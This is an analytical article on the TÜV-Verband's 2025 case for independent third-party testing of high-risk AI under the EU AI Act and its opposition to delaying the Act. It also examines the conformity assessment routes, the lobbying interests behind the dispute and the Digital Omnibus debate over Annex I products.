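# The TÜV-Verband's case for independent AI testing and against delaying the EU AI Act, 2025

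## The TÜV organisations and how the AI Act has high-risk AI checked

The TÜV-Verband is the Berlin-based association that represents Germany's TÜV companies in politics. These companies test and certify products such as cars and medical devices. In 2025 the association argued that the European Union should apply its AI Act on schedule and that independent bodies should test high-risk AI, while industry groups and several governments asked for a delay. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It prohibits a few uses of AI and places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or helps doctors reach a diagnosis. A provider (the company that develops such a system, or sells it under its own name) must show that the system meets those requirements before selling it. For most high-risk systems,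 however, the provider checks this itself, so applying the Act on schedule would not by itself have met the TÜV-Verband's demand for independent testing.

### Who the TÜV organisations are

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. In its account of the brand, TÜV NORD traces the companies back to associations that inspected steam boilers. The name is now a trademark that only TÜV companies and their subsidiaries may use. In Germany, they are best known for vehicle inspections and driving tests. *Members*, an old profile by the European Transport Safety Council, puts both in the millions each year.

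The association's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists 14 members, all organisations that sell advice, testing, inspection, certification and training. They paid just over €3.75 million in fees in 2025, and TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland each contributed more than a tenth of that. The association spent about €1.12 million on lobbying that year. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, speaks for it in public. Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany* reports that, after the German coalition government collapsed, he urged that national implementation not be left to the next government.

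TÜV AI.Lab is a separate company that five TÜV firms (SÜD, Rheinland, NORD, Hessen and Thüringen) founded as a joint venture in October 2023, according to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a profile by a European project in which the lab takes part. Its job is to turn the Act's requirements into measurable criteria and test methods, and to help write technical standards. Its chief executive, Franziska Weindauer, was previously a digital policy adviser in the Federal Chancellery and head of policy at Bitkom, the digital industry association, according to AIDAQ's *Franziska Weindauer*, a conference biography.

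Both organisations belong to companies that would earn money from wider testing duties, but their position is older than the 2025 dispute. In an earlier statement to the Bundestag, Bühler's TÜV-Verband wanted a notified body to examine every high-risk system before sale. A notified body is a testing organisation that a member state has designated for this task under EU law. The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), a paper for the final negotiations on the Act, repeated the demand because, it argued, only an independent check could rule out a provider's conflicts of interest. It added that testers would usually need extensive access to data, including source code and training data. The legislators required examination by a notified body for only part of the high-risk category.

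### What a conformity assessment is

The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an overview by a German technology association that also sells AI services, lists what the assessment covers: risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The assessment also covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for developing the product and monitoring it after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a continuously learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

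A voluntary certificate can look much like a legally required one. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) advertises a seal for a "tested AI application", and the published criteria draw on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company may want the seal to win customers' trust, but it can sell its product without one, and the seal does not replace the legal procedure.

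Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, use "audit" more loosely, for any process in which an auditor evaluates an AI system against specific criteria and reports to the company, the public or a regulator. The auditor can be a journalist or an academic and can choose the criteria, whereas the law fixes the criteria for a conformity assessment. A high-risk system may not enter the market without one. National authorities carry out market surveillance, which means they police products already on the market and do not approve each one beforehand.

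The legal requirements are general, and harmonised standards are the European technical standards that translate them into detailed procedures. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for AI. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may choose another technical solution, but then they have to justify it, and the cost and uncertainty lead most of them to follow the standard.

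### The routes under Article 43

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure based on why it counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and Annex I lists EU product laws. The account below uses the original wording, as in the European Commission's *Article 43*, because the parties argued over that version in 2025.

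A tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants falls under employment, one of the areas in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. For all of these areas, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which no outside body takes part. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. The provider checks itself whether or not harmonised standards exist, but without them it is less certain what will satisfy an authority later. Recruitment software can fall outside the high-risk category, and so avoid this check, if it performs a narrow procedural task or otherwise does not materially influence a decision,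 but a tool that ranks candidates is unlikely to qualify.

A remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database, falls under point 1 of Annex III. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither exists, or the provider has applied the standard only in part, it must use a notified body. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the approved management system and carries out further tests of the AI system. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, so a TÜV company would not be involved.

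Every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body until the standards are complete, after which providers can avoid one by using the standards. By helping to write standards, TÜV AI.Lab is therefore helping to make this part of its owners' market optional.

Diagnostic software follows a different procedure. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, one of twelve product laws in Section A of Annex I, sorts devices into classes by risk and requires a notified body for most devices above the lowest class. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires third-party assessment. The manufacturer of the diagnostic software therefore already needs a notified body under the medical devices law. Article 43 of the AI Act keeps that law's assessment procedure and adds the AI requirements to it.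 Applying standards helps the manufacturer show compliance but does not remove the need for a notified body. Some product laws do let manufacturers skip third-party assessment by applying product standards, as with certain machines. For high-risk AI, manufacturers can use this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If the Act had been delayed, a notified body would still have assessed the diagnostic software, but not against the Act's AI requirements.

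Article 43 provides no procedure for cars, aircraft and other products under Section B of Annex I. The EU has to separately write the AI requirements into the laws covering those products, so a later proposal to move more products to Section B mattered a great deal to the TÜV organisations.

### How a testing company becomes a notified body

A testing company first has to show that it is competent, independent and impartial, usually through accreditation by a national accreditation body, which in Germany is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS). Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own notified-body procedure because it covers both the certification of products and the audit of a management system. The competent national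 authority then designates the company. Under the original text, bodies already designated under a law in Section A could also examine AI requirements if the authorities had checked them against certain of the AI Act's rules on independence and competence. The TÜV-Verband wanted to keep this arrangement. Its declared aims in the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026) include extending existing designations to AI and avoiding a second application.

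Providers choose their notified body and sign a contract with it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The criticism weakens the TÜV-Verband's 2023 claim that independent testing excludes conflicts of interest. Even an outside tester with no stake in the sale of a particular system has an interest in keeping the provider as a customer. Accreditation and state supervision are meant to limit the effect of that interest.

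The original timetable, given in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, left a year to set up this system of checks. The rules on notified bodies applied from 2 August 2025. The obligations for Annex III systems, including the CV tool and the biometric system, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products under Annex I, such as the diagnostic software, on 2 August 2027. An amendment of July 2026 has since moved the two later dates.

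### Where the procedures suit AI poorly

Jacobs and colleagues all work for DAkkS but write in their own name. They mapped every procedure available under the Act and the Section A laws. Their main complaint is that the Act borrows from product law, so whether AI in a machine or a toy counts as high-risk depends on how dangerous legislators considered that product before anyone put AI into it. AI can make a formerly harmless product riskier, a problem acknowledged in the Act's own recitals, but the classification rule doesn't account for this. The new Machinery Regulation partly fixes the problem by requiring third-party assessment for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Most of the other product laws contain nothing comparable. Jacobs and colleagues also found that most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even in high-risk classes, so none of the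 high-risk requirements apply to AI inside them.

Their second point is that an assessment has to include the organisation behind the system and continued surveillance while it is in use, because a single inspection cannot settle much about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. The Act's notified-body procedure largely does both, but it is compulsory only for biometric systems, and only where standards are missing or not fully applied. Internal control involves one check of the management system and no outside surveillance of it. Several product-law procedures let a body examine a specimen of the product without auditing the management system. The Commission's 2025 amendment proposal would have added that audit but removed the compulsory examination of the AI system's documentation. They thought this only replaced one gap with another. The text that legislators adopted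 in 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* prints beside the old one, requires the audit, the documentation examination and surveillance for Section A products. The DAkkS staff got what they had asked for on this point, but nothing comparable changed for the CV tool.

Even with better procedures, testers would still lack some of the tools they need. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) wrote in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, a set of TÜV AI.Lab slides from September 2024, that nobody can calculate failure probabilities for AI models as engineers do for mechanical parts, that there are few statistics from past tests, and that many areas lack established test methods and metrics. They added that developers change their systems so quickly that certification needs continuous monitoring and some repeat certification. These limits matter for the whole dispute because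 the usefulness of mandatory testing depends on the quality of the tests.

Berendt and colleagues, writing for the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute, concede that third-party audits guarantee nothing but still want them made mandatory. They point out that the areas left to internal control are the most sensitive for fundamental rights. They cite a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and a US lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants. They argue that in both cases outsiders raised the alarm and internal checks did not. The Workday case is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the court's decision to let an age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action was procedural, not a finding that the software discriminated. Rotterdam is better evidence, but it supports outside scrutiny in general,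 which journalists and civil society can also provide, more than it supports notified bodies in particular.

The paper's idea of a third party is wider than the TÜV-Verband's and includes academics, journalists and affected communities alongside accredited testers. The paper also proposes periodic re-audits and a central register of results. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, so its support for the TÜV position is not wholly independent.

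The Institute urged the German government to press for a delegated act under Article 43(6), which empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8 of Annex III without reopening the whole law. In deciding, the Commission must consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. When the paper appeared in November 2025, no provider had yet been required to carry out an internal control, so its effectiveness could not yet be judged, and every postponement of the high-risk obligations would delay that assessment further.

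## The 2025 arguments over stopping the clock

"Stop the clock" was the slogan for postponing the parts of the AI Act that did not yet apply, especially the obligations for high-risk systems. Companies and several governments took it up in the first half of 2025. The TÜV-Verband had already been urging faster action for some months, but mainly on the German law needed to implement the Act.

### What the TÜV organisations said about the timetable

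When the German coalition collapsed in November 2024, the national law implementing the AI Act stalled. Bühler, presenting a survey on AI timed for ChatGPT's second anniversary, urged politicians not to wait for the next government and asked the opposition to cooperate. According to Börsen-Zeitung, he called further delay "harmful in terms of competition policy". He argued that the law would give companies and testing organisations certainty in their planning. He also wanted Europe to quickly develop a leading market for AI testing and certification, so that trustworthy AI would become a European selling point.

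The Act's obligations apply directly in every member state on dates fixed in the Act, while the German law settles who supervises companies and who designates the testers. A call to pass that law at once was therefore not yet an argument against stopping the clock, since someone could make it and still accept a later date for high-risk systems.

The available record for 2025 is limited. In June, the association used its main Lobbyregister entry on the Act to ask for high standards across the EU, a risk-based approach and a strong role for independent testing, with medicine and transport as examples. A second entry, the TÜV-Verband's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025), dates from 10 October and concerns the digital ministry's draft of the implementing law. In it, the association asked for legal and planning certainty for notified bodies, for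 instance about the criteria for accrediting and designating them. The association did not mention a postponement in either entry.

In May 2026, the newest position paper under the TÜV-Verband's main entry in the Lobbyregister dated from November 2024. That proves little, because the register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so a letter to Brussels or an interview would not appear in it. BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V*, a trade outlet's list of the association's articles from September 2024 to June 2025, includes headlines on cyberattacks, X-ray machines, chatbot errors and, in November 2024, passing important laws before the election, but none on delaying the AI Act. No dated statement by TÜV AI.Lab on a postponement has surfaced from these months either.

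Up to 18 November 2025, the documented TÜV position was to implement the Act quickly and have independent bodies test high-risk AI. This fairly naturally implies opposition to a pause, but that is an inference.

### How the call for a pause spread

Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, says he was the first in Germany to publicly demand a pause. In the Bavarian government's May 2026 press release, *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe*, he said he had made the demand a year earlier and that people had at first at best smiled at it.

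By June 2025 ministers were openly discussing a delay. At a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg, the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalírek proposed postponing some of the parts not yet in force by another two years, heise online's *AI Regulation* reports. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was more cautious. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) quotes him as "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", because the technical standards were late. His ministry also pushed for a one-year delay, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. It made two further requests that the late standards did not explain. It wanted lighter obligations for small and medium-sized companies, and it wanted to remove the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk AI examine beforehand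 how it could affect people's rights.

In late June, CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology companies, called for a pause. Bitkom, where TÜV AI.Lab's chief executive once headed policy, also wanted more time. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission's spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

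That refusal lasted about two months. By early September the Commission was preparing to decide whether to propose a pause, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* that the decision was running late. The Commission was behind on an AI strategy for industry, and member states were behind on setting up their supervisory authorities, so a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives advise on the Act, was moved from 18 September to 24 October. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, President Emmanuel Macron backed a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed a postponement the next day.

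### The case for more time

Supporters of a delay argued mainly that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had been due to deliver the harmonised standards in spring 2025, but by then expected the work to run into 2026. A company that designs a high-risk system must decide early how to log its behaviour, document its training data and build in human oversight. If it does so without a standard, it may have to redo the work once the standard appears. ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, therefore wanted the deadline to depend on the standards. In its October reply to the draft German law, ZVEI (2025) said a deadline 24 months after the standards became available would be realistic.

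Guidance was going to arrive late even if the Commission met its deadline. As Kilian (2024) told the Bundestag's digital committee, the Act gave the Commission 18 months from its entry into force to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. That meant February 2026, so a company unsure whether its software was covered would have had six months to find out and comply before the first high-risk obligations took effect.

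The second argument was a shortage of testers. ZVEI warned of a considerable bottleneck in approving new AI products. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, feared in its *Stellungnahme* (2025) that the testing bodies might be ready too late. Medical device manufacturers had particular reason to worry, because designating notified bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation had taken much longer than legislators expected. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a paper by the German medical technology association, counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices in Europe, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. BVMed asked for at least 24 more months. TÜV SÜD, itself a testing company, confirmed part of this in a press release from late November 2025, which noted that the procedures for designating notified bodies under the AI Act were still going on.

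Extending existing designations to AI, as the TÜV-Verband wanted, would have shortened the queue without moving the deadline. But it would not have produced the missing standards, and 51 experienced bodies are of limited use without agreed standards to test against.

The third argument was cost. The European Commission later adopted it too, reasoning that late standards, authorities and testing bodies could make compliance more expensive than necessary. The best-known evidence of companies' difficulties comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which combines qualitative interviews, for which Jana Costas was responsible, with legal and political analysis by Philipp Hacker and Robert Kilian. A first version appeared as a white paper in October, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, issued the full study after the Commission's proposal.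 Smaller companies in particular had trouble with overlapping rules, such as where the AI Act overlaps with data protection law and the EU's cybersecurity and product safety laws.

Such interviews can show what a problem looks like from inside a company, but not how many companies have it or what it costs them. The finding also supports a delay less than it first seems to, because two overlapping laws will still overlap two years later unless somebody rewrites one of them. In the preface to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the foundation's project manager insists that simplification means more precise rules, not deregulation. Kilian, one of the study's three authors, also had ties to a party in the dispute, having spoken to the Bundestag in 2024 on behalf of the KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies. The KI Bundesverband (2025) described the postponement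 of the high-risk duties as one of its long-standing demands.

### The TÜV argument and the replies to it

The TÜV position rests mainly on the claim that outside testers find faults that providers miss or prefer not to see. In its 2023 paper on the final negotiations, the TÜV-Verband argued that certification by a notified body also ensures that a system meets every mandatory requirement, and called such bodies a core pillar of European product law. Its 2025 publications offer some indirect support. According to two headlines in the BigData-Insider list, one in eight X-ray machines shows defects, and almost one in three AI users finds errors in ChatGPT and similar tools.

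Neither figure is strong evidence for independent AI testing. The X-ray machines were already in use, and inspectors of such equipment know what to measure. Users noticed the ChatGPT errors in a general chatbot, not a high-risk system, and nothing shows that a tester would have caught them before release. TÜV AI.Lab's own staff conceded in 2024 that many areas of AI lack established test methods. Bühler wanted systematic statistics on damage caused by AI, without which nobody can compare tested systems with untested ones. A competent outsider could plausibly find things a provider overlooks, but how often this happens with AI was unknown in 2025.

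A second premise is that people will only trust AI if someone independent has checked it. Bühler (2022) had already told the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung am 26. September 2022* that requirements alone would not create an "ecosystem of trust", and that checks suited to the risk would give companies legal certainty and help them sell their innovations. In the survey he presented in late 2024, which covered around 1,000 people aged 16 and over, 83% considered mandatory safety tests by independent organisations a precondition for safe and ethical AI products, and 76% wanted protection from the technology's possible risks. Half of those who used AI had little or no trust in its results.

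The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* gives further figures from apparently the same survey, which the polling firm Forsa conducted for the association among 1,001 people. It reports that 45% of respondents had little confidence that government policy would contain the risks of AI, and 23% had none. Concern has not faded since. The TÜV-Verband's September 2026 press release, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, reports that 79% of Germans feared incalculable risks from AI.

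With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about three percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the large majority for independent testing. But respondents did not have to weigh testing against higher prices or later products. Their answers also reveal little about public views on the timetable, since 72% had never heard of the AI Act. The survey even contains evidence against the idea that people must trust AI before they will use it. The share of Germans using generative AI rose from 37% to 53% in about a year, although there were no mandatory tests and half the users doubted the results. The trust argument could still hold for high-risk uses, since people may well be more demanding about a diagnosis than about a chatbot, but the published answers do not separate the two.

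The third premise, that firm dates give companies and testers certainty, appears in both the 2024 statement and the register entry of October 2025. A testing company has to hire specialists and apply for designation long before it has customers, and it will hesitate if the date of the obligation may change. ZVEI's proposal would have left companies and testers without a calendar date until the standards were ready, because the deadline would only have started running then.

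But a fixed date does not tell a company what it has to do by then, which was the complaint about the standards. The debate itself also caused much of the uncertainty about the date. Tomasz Snażyk, head of the business group AI Chamber, wanted the EU either to impose the rules or to postpone them, in his words "let's stop the clock" (Dataconomy, *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned*, 2025). On this view, agreeing in June 2025 to a short postponement with a new fixed date would have made planning easier than five more months of speculation did. The certainty argument is therefore strong against an open-ended delay but weak against a short one with a fixed end.

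Finally, a delay penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for work their competitors can now put off. Bühler's remarks on competition and on trustworthy AI as a selling point come close to this argument, but the clearest version comes from outside the TÜV organisations. vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, argued in its comments on the implementing law that effective enforcement also benefits competitors who obey the law. The usual answer is that early preparation isn't wasted if the obligations arrive later, which is true of documentation and better training data but less true of money spent on meeting a particular deadline. Companies that had prepared without standards also risked having to adapt their work whichever date applied. Nobody seems to have measured how large either group was.

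### Who else wanted the Act applied on time

Consumer organisations were the TÜV-Verband's most visible German allies. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its supervisory authorities, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that consumer groups and regulators were urging the government to appoint one. vzbv argued that consumers depend on a working authority because the Act gives them few rights of their own, mainly to complain and to have a high-risk decision explained. *Between Ambition and Reality*, a blog post by the IT vendor ayedo and only a rough guide, lists vzbv and ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, as opponents of a delay. It lists IBM, Siemens and the Federation of German Industries as supporters.

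The consumer groups and the TÜV-Verband both wanted the AI Act applied promptly, but for different reasons. In October, vzbv asked for a strong public authority with a complaints portal that people can use. Such an authority would deal with a faulty CV-screening tool whether or not a notified body had examined it.

Other testers supported the TÜV-Verband more on the system of testing than on the start date. Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) is a joint reply to the Commission from notified bodies for medical devices, some of them TÜV companies. It defends the existing framework of EU product law as the basis for the AI Act. IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med* summarises their message as a warning that simplification must not compromise safety or fairness in the market. A later start was compatible with that message and of some use to notified bodies still waiting for their own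 designation.

### What a delay would have postponed

The first high-risk obligations, due in August 2026, covered the uses listed in Annex III. Providers check their own systems for nearly all of these uses, so a delay would mostly have postponed this internal control. DIHK likewise described external testing as relevant to products under Annex I and to biometrics. TÜV SÜD was less exact in its November press release, telling customers that AI products and applications "in higher risk classes" must have a notified body verify their conformity. Recruitment software, for example, is high-risk but does not require verification by a notified body.

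Most of the systems due to come under the rules in August 2026 would not have been independently tested, which weakens arguments on both sides. The shortage of testers was no reason to postpone the rules for recruitment, education or credit scoring, because providers there don't need a tester. Only the missing standards could justify a delay in those areas. The TÜV-Verband could not defend the August 2026 date by citing the benefits of independent testing. The better argument for that date was that providers would have had to examine their data and arrange human oversight, and authorities could have punished those who did not.

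Biometrics is the exception. Providers can avoid a notified body once the harmonised standards are complete, so a delay could do more than postpone the testers' work. If the obligations had started in August 2026 without standards, providers would have had to use notified bodies for a period. If the obligations start only after the standards are finished, as ZVEI wanted, that period may never come.

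For products under Annex I, such as diagnostic software, independent tests would not have covered the AI requirements during a delay. Those requirements were not due to apply until August 2027, which left more time to solve the shortage of testers without a delay.

### The testers' own interest

Testing companies earn money when the law requires tests, and the TÜV organisations make little effort to hide this. Bühler asked for a leading market in AI testing. TÜV Rheinland and the TÜV-Verband registered identically worded lobbying aims in the Lobbyregister. In February 2026 the TÜV-Verband registered its lobbying on the Commission's proposal under a title that ends "im Sinne der Prüfstellen" ("in the interest of the testing bodies").

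The TÜV companies also profit from the Act where it requires no test. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025), the company offered around 50 AI courses in November 2025, and those on the Act's legal requirements were among the most popular. In July, TÜV SÜD (2025) launched a test mark for AI outside the strict rules, with software for automatic sliding doors as one of the first uses. On 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's deadlines. Six days later, in a press release promoting a voluntary attestation of conformity, TÜV SÜD told readers that deadlines were approaching. This was legally correct because the old dates still applied, but a company that sells preparation for a deadline has little reason to emphasize that it might be postponed.

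The TÜV organisations do not appear to have answered this objection directly. Their closest reply is that independent tests exclude the provider's conflict of interest, but that does not address the tester's own. A better defence would be that the companies that signed the July letter also stood to gain, since every year of delay saved them compliance costs, and that an interest on either side is a reason to check an argument rather than reject it. Two premises serve the TÜV companies' business most directly, that outside tests catch more faults and that public trust depends on them. These have the least evidence specific to high-risk AI. The case for firm dates does not need such evidence, and consumer groups with nothing to sell were also pressing for prompt enforcement.

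## The Digital Omnibus and the dispute over one AI law for all products

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published COM(2025) 836, the Digital Omnibus on AI. An "omnibus" is EU jargon for a law that amends many existing provisions at once. The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk obligations, change how testing companies become notified bodies, and test some AI systems itself. The proposal left every product law where it was in Annex I, but within months the TÜV organisations were arguing mainly about Annex I and hardly at all about the postponement.

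### A start date tied to the standards

Companies had complained that the standards would come too late, so the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would tie the start of the obligations to them. The Commission would first have to decide that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The obligations would begin six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for AI in products under Annex I, such as diagnostic software. They would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so the delay could last at most 16 months and 12 months respectively.

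A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have brought recruitment software under the rules on 1 September 2027 and diagnostic software on 1 March 2028. A decision after early June 2027 would have made no difference to recruitment software, because the final date would have come first.

The Commission did not define "adequate". The measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines, so in principle the Commission could have started the countdown with guidelines alone. That would have brought testing companies some customers among providers of biometric systems, who need a notified body until standards or common specifications exist.

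Industry got less time than it had asked for. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) had requested at least 24 more months for both annexes. Daniel Abbou, managing director of the KI Bundesverband, nevertheless called the draft a first ray of hope for Europe's AI companies. In March 2026 the KI Bundesverband (2026), which wanted the delay, still welcomed the package but complained that the Commission's trigger created uncertainty. Companies would have known the last possible date but not the actual one, and might have had only six months' notice of it. The TÜV-Verband had argued for firm dates on similar grounds.

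The proposal also affected products already on sale. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system sold before the start date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission wanted to clarify that this exemption covers a whole type and model. A manufacturer that had lawfully sold one unit before the start date could then keep selling identical units without additional certification. Only systems intended for public authorities would have to comply in any case, by 2 August 2030. The delay is therefore worse for safety than it appears from the dates, because every month of postponement would have added models that nobody ever had to assess under the Act. It is hard to tell how much worse, since developers often redesign AI software and would then lose the exemption.

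The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept for the postponement, since a fixed date was an obvious alternative to the trigger. The Commission estimated that the proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million.

### New rules for testers, and a new tester

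The Commission kept the rule that let existing notified bodies for medical devices or machines also examine AI, but made it temporary. These bodies would have to apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, by roughly early 2028.

The Commission tried to limit the extra work by letting testing companies reuse their existing documents and, in some sectors, submit a single application for both designations. The single application was possible only where the relevant product law provided for it, and the Commission gave the two regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics as examples. A company that tests machines might still have had to apply twice.

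Applicants would also have to state which systems they were competent to test, using a new list of codes. The list had twelve codes for the product laws in Section A, nine for biometric systems and ten for types of technology, from expert systems to agentic AI. A body testing a machine that relies on camera images would need the machinery code and probably the one for image and video processing. The codes are a sensible response to the worry that an experienced machine inspector may know little about machine learning, but proving competence in each one could slow down designation.

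The most unusual change would make the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, when the same company develops both the model and the system. The office would also supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system was high-risk and needed third-party assessment, the Commission would test it before sale or have a notified body do so on its behalf.

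Few systems would have met all these conditions. The part on general-purpose models excluded AI in products under Annex I, and among the uses in Annex III only biometrics can require a notified body. One example would be emotion recognition software that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. TÜV companies could no longer have won such a customer directly and would have depended on the Commission to pass on the work. The arrangement would partly have answered the criticism that providers choose their own testers, because the notified body would have acted for the Commission, though the provider would still have paid it. One weakness was that the Commission would later have had to police systems it had approved itself.

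### What the TÜV-Verband asked for in February 2026

The association's first documented response came three months after the proposal. It registered its lobbying on 16 February 2026, and on 20 February it sent an 11-page statement to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and several ministries, including those for digital affairs and finance.

The TÜV-Verband's lobby register entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), summarises the aims of this lobbying. The association wanted legal certainty, workable procedures for designating notified bodies, and the rapid development of testing and market surveillance in Germany. It accepted simplification as long as this did not weaken protection for consumers, safety and fundamental rights. It asked for clear rules on designation, the testing of general-purpose AI, documentation, and regulatory sandboxes,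 in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision.

These aims do not include keeping the original dates. The four areas match parts of the proposal that would have changed the testers' work. For example, notified bodies would have had to accept simplified documentation from small and medium-sized companies and from somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The association did not say which rule it preferred in each area, except on designation, where it wanted to avoid a second application. The proposed duty to apply again within 18 months conflicted with this aim, at least in sectors without a single procedure.

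### From Section A to Section B

Machines, toys and medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, unlike in Section B. BDI had asked the Commission to exclude Annex I from the Act and regulate industrial AI sector by sector. The Commission did not, but by March 2026 the omnibus debate included proposals to move high-risk products into Section B.

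For the TÜV organisations, such a move was a bigger threat than the postponement. The Commission's delay would have ended in August 2028 at the latest, but the AI requirements for a product moved to Section B don't apply until the EU finishes another set of rules.

The Commission proposed amending seven articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation to require that future rules on AI safety components take the high-risk requirements "into account". It called this a technical correction, needed to ensure the requirements were fully covered. More than a year after the AI Act became law, the EU was still closing gaps for a sector that had been in Section B from the start. An obligation to take the requirements into account is also weaker than applying them directly.

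### The open letter of 11 March 2026

Nine organisations objected to the move in an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* ("No fragmentation of EU AI regulation", 2026). They wanted to keep the horizontal approach, with one set of AI requirements for all sectors. The signatories were the TÜV-Verband, TÜV AI.Lab, the testing company DEKRA, AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society, ALLAI, ForHumanity, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University.

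Their first argument was that separate rules would create more bureaucracy. Legislators would have to develop AI safety requirements again in many product laws, with no guarantee that they would do so, or when. Companies would then face different standards, timetables and test procedures.

Whether this is true depends on the company. A supplier that sells the same image recognition software to makers of machines, toys and medical devices would rather deal with one set of rules. A manufacturer that only makes presses has less to gain, because it has to know machinery law anyway and the AI Act is an additional law. No manufacturer of such products signed the letter, and BDI, which speaks for many of them, wanted the opposite. That doesn't refute the argument, but manufacturers know better than testers and civil society groups which rules are a burden to them.

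The second argument was about safety. The signatories said that most EU product laws, including those on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment, contained no specific AI requirements. The laws on machines and medical devices covered software, but not central AI risks such as robustness, data governance (how a provider selects and checks its data) and transparency. Two weeks later, TÜV AI.Lab (2026) developed the point in an analysis of the product laws. It conceded that machinery law covered some aspects of AI, but concluded that removing the products from the Act would amount to deregulation. It estimated that new sectoral rules would take effect in the early 2030s at the earliest, leaving a gap of several years.

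This is the strongest of the three arguments, because anyone can check it against the texts of the laws. The estimate of the early 2030s is less certain and depends largely on the legal route. Amending each product law through Parliament and Council takes years, while the Commission can adopt delegated acts (detailed rules under powers delegated by legislators) more quickly. Even then, the new rules would need standards, and the AI Act's own standards were already late.

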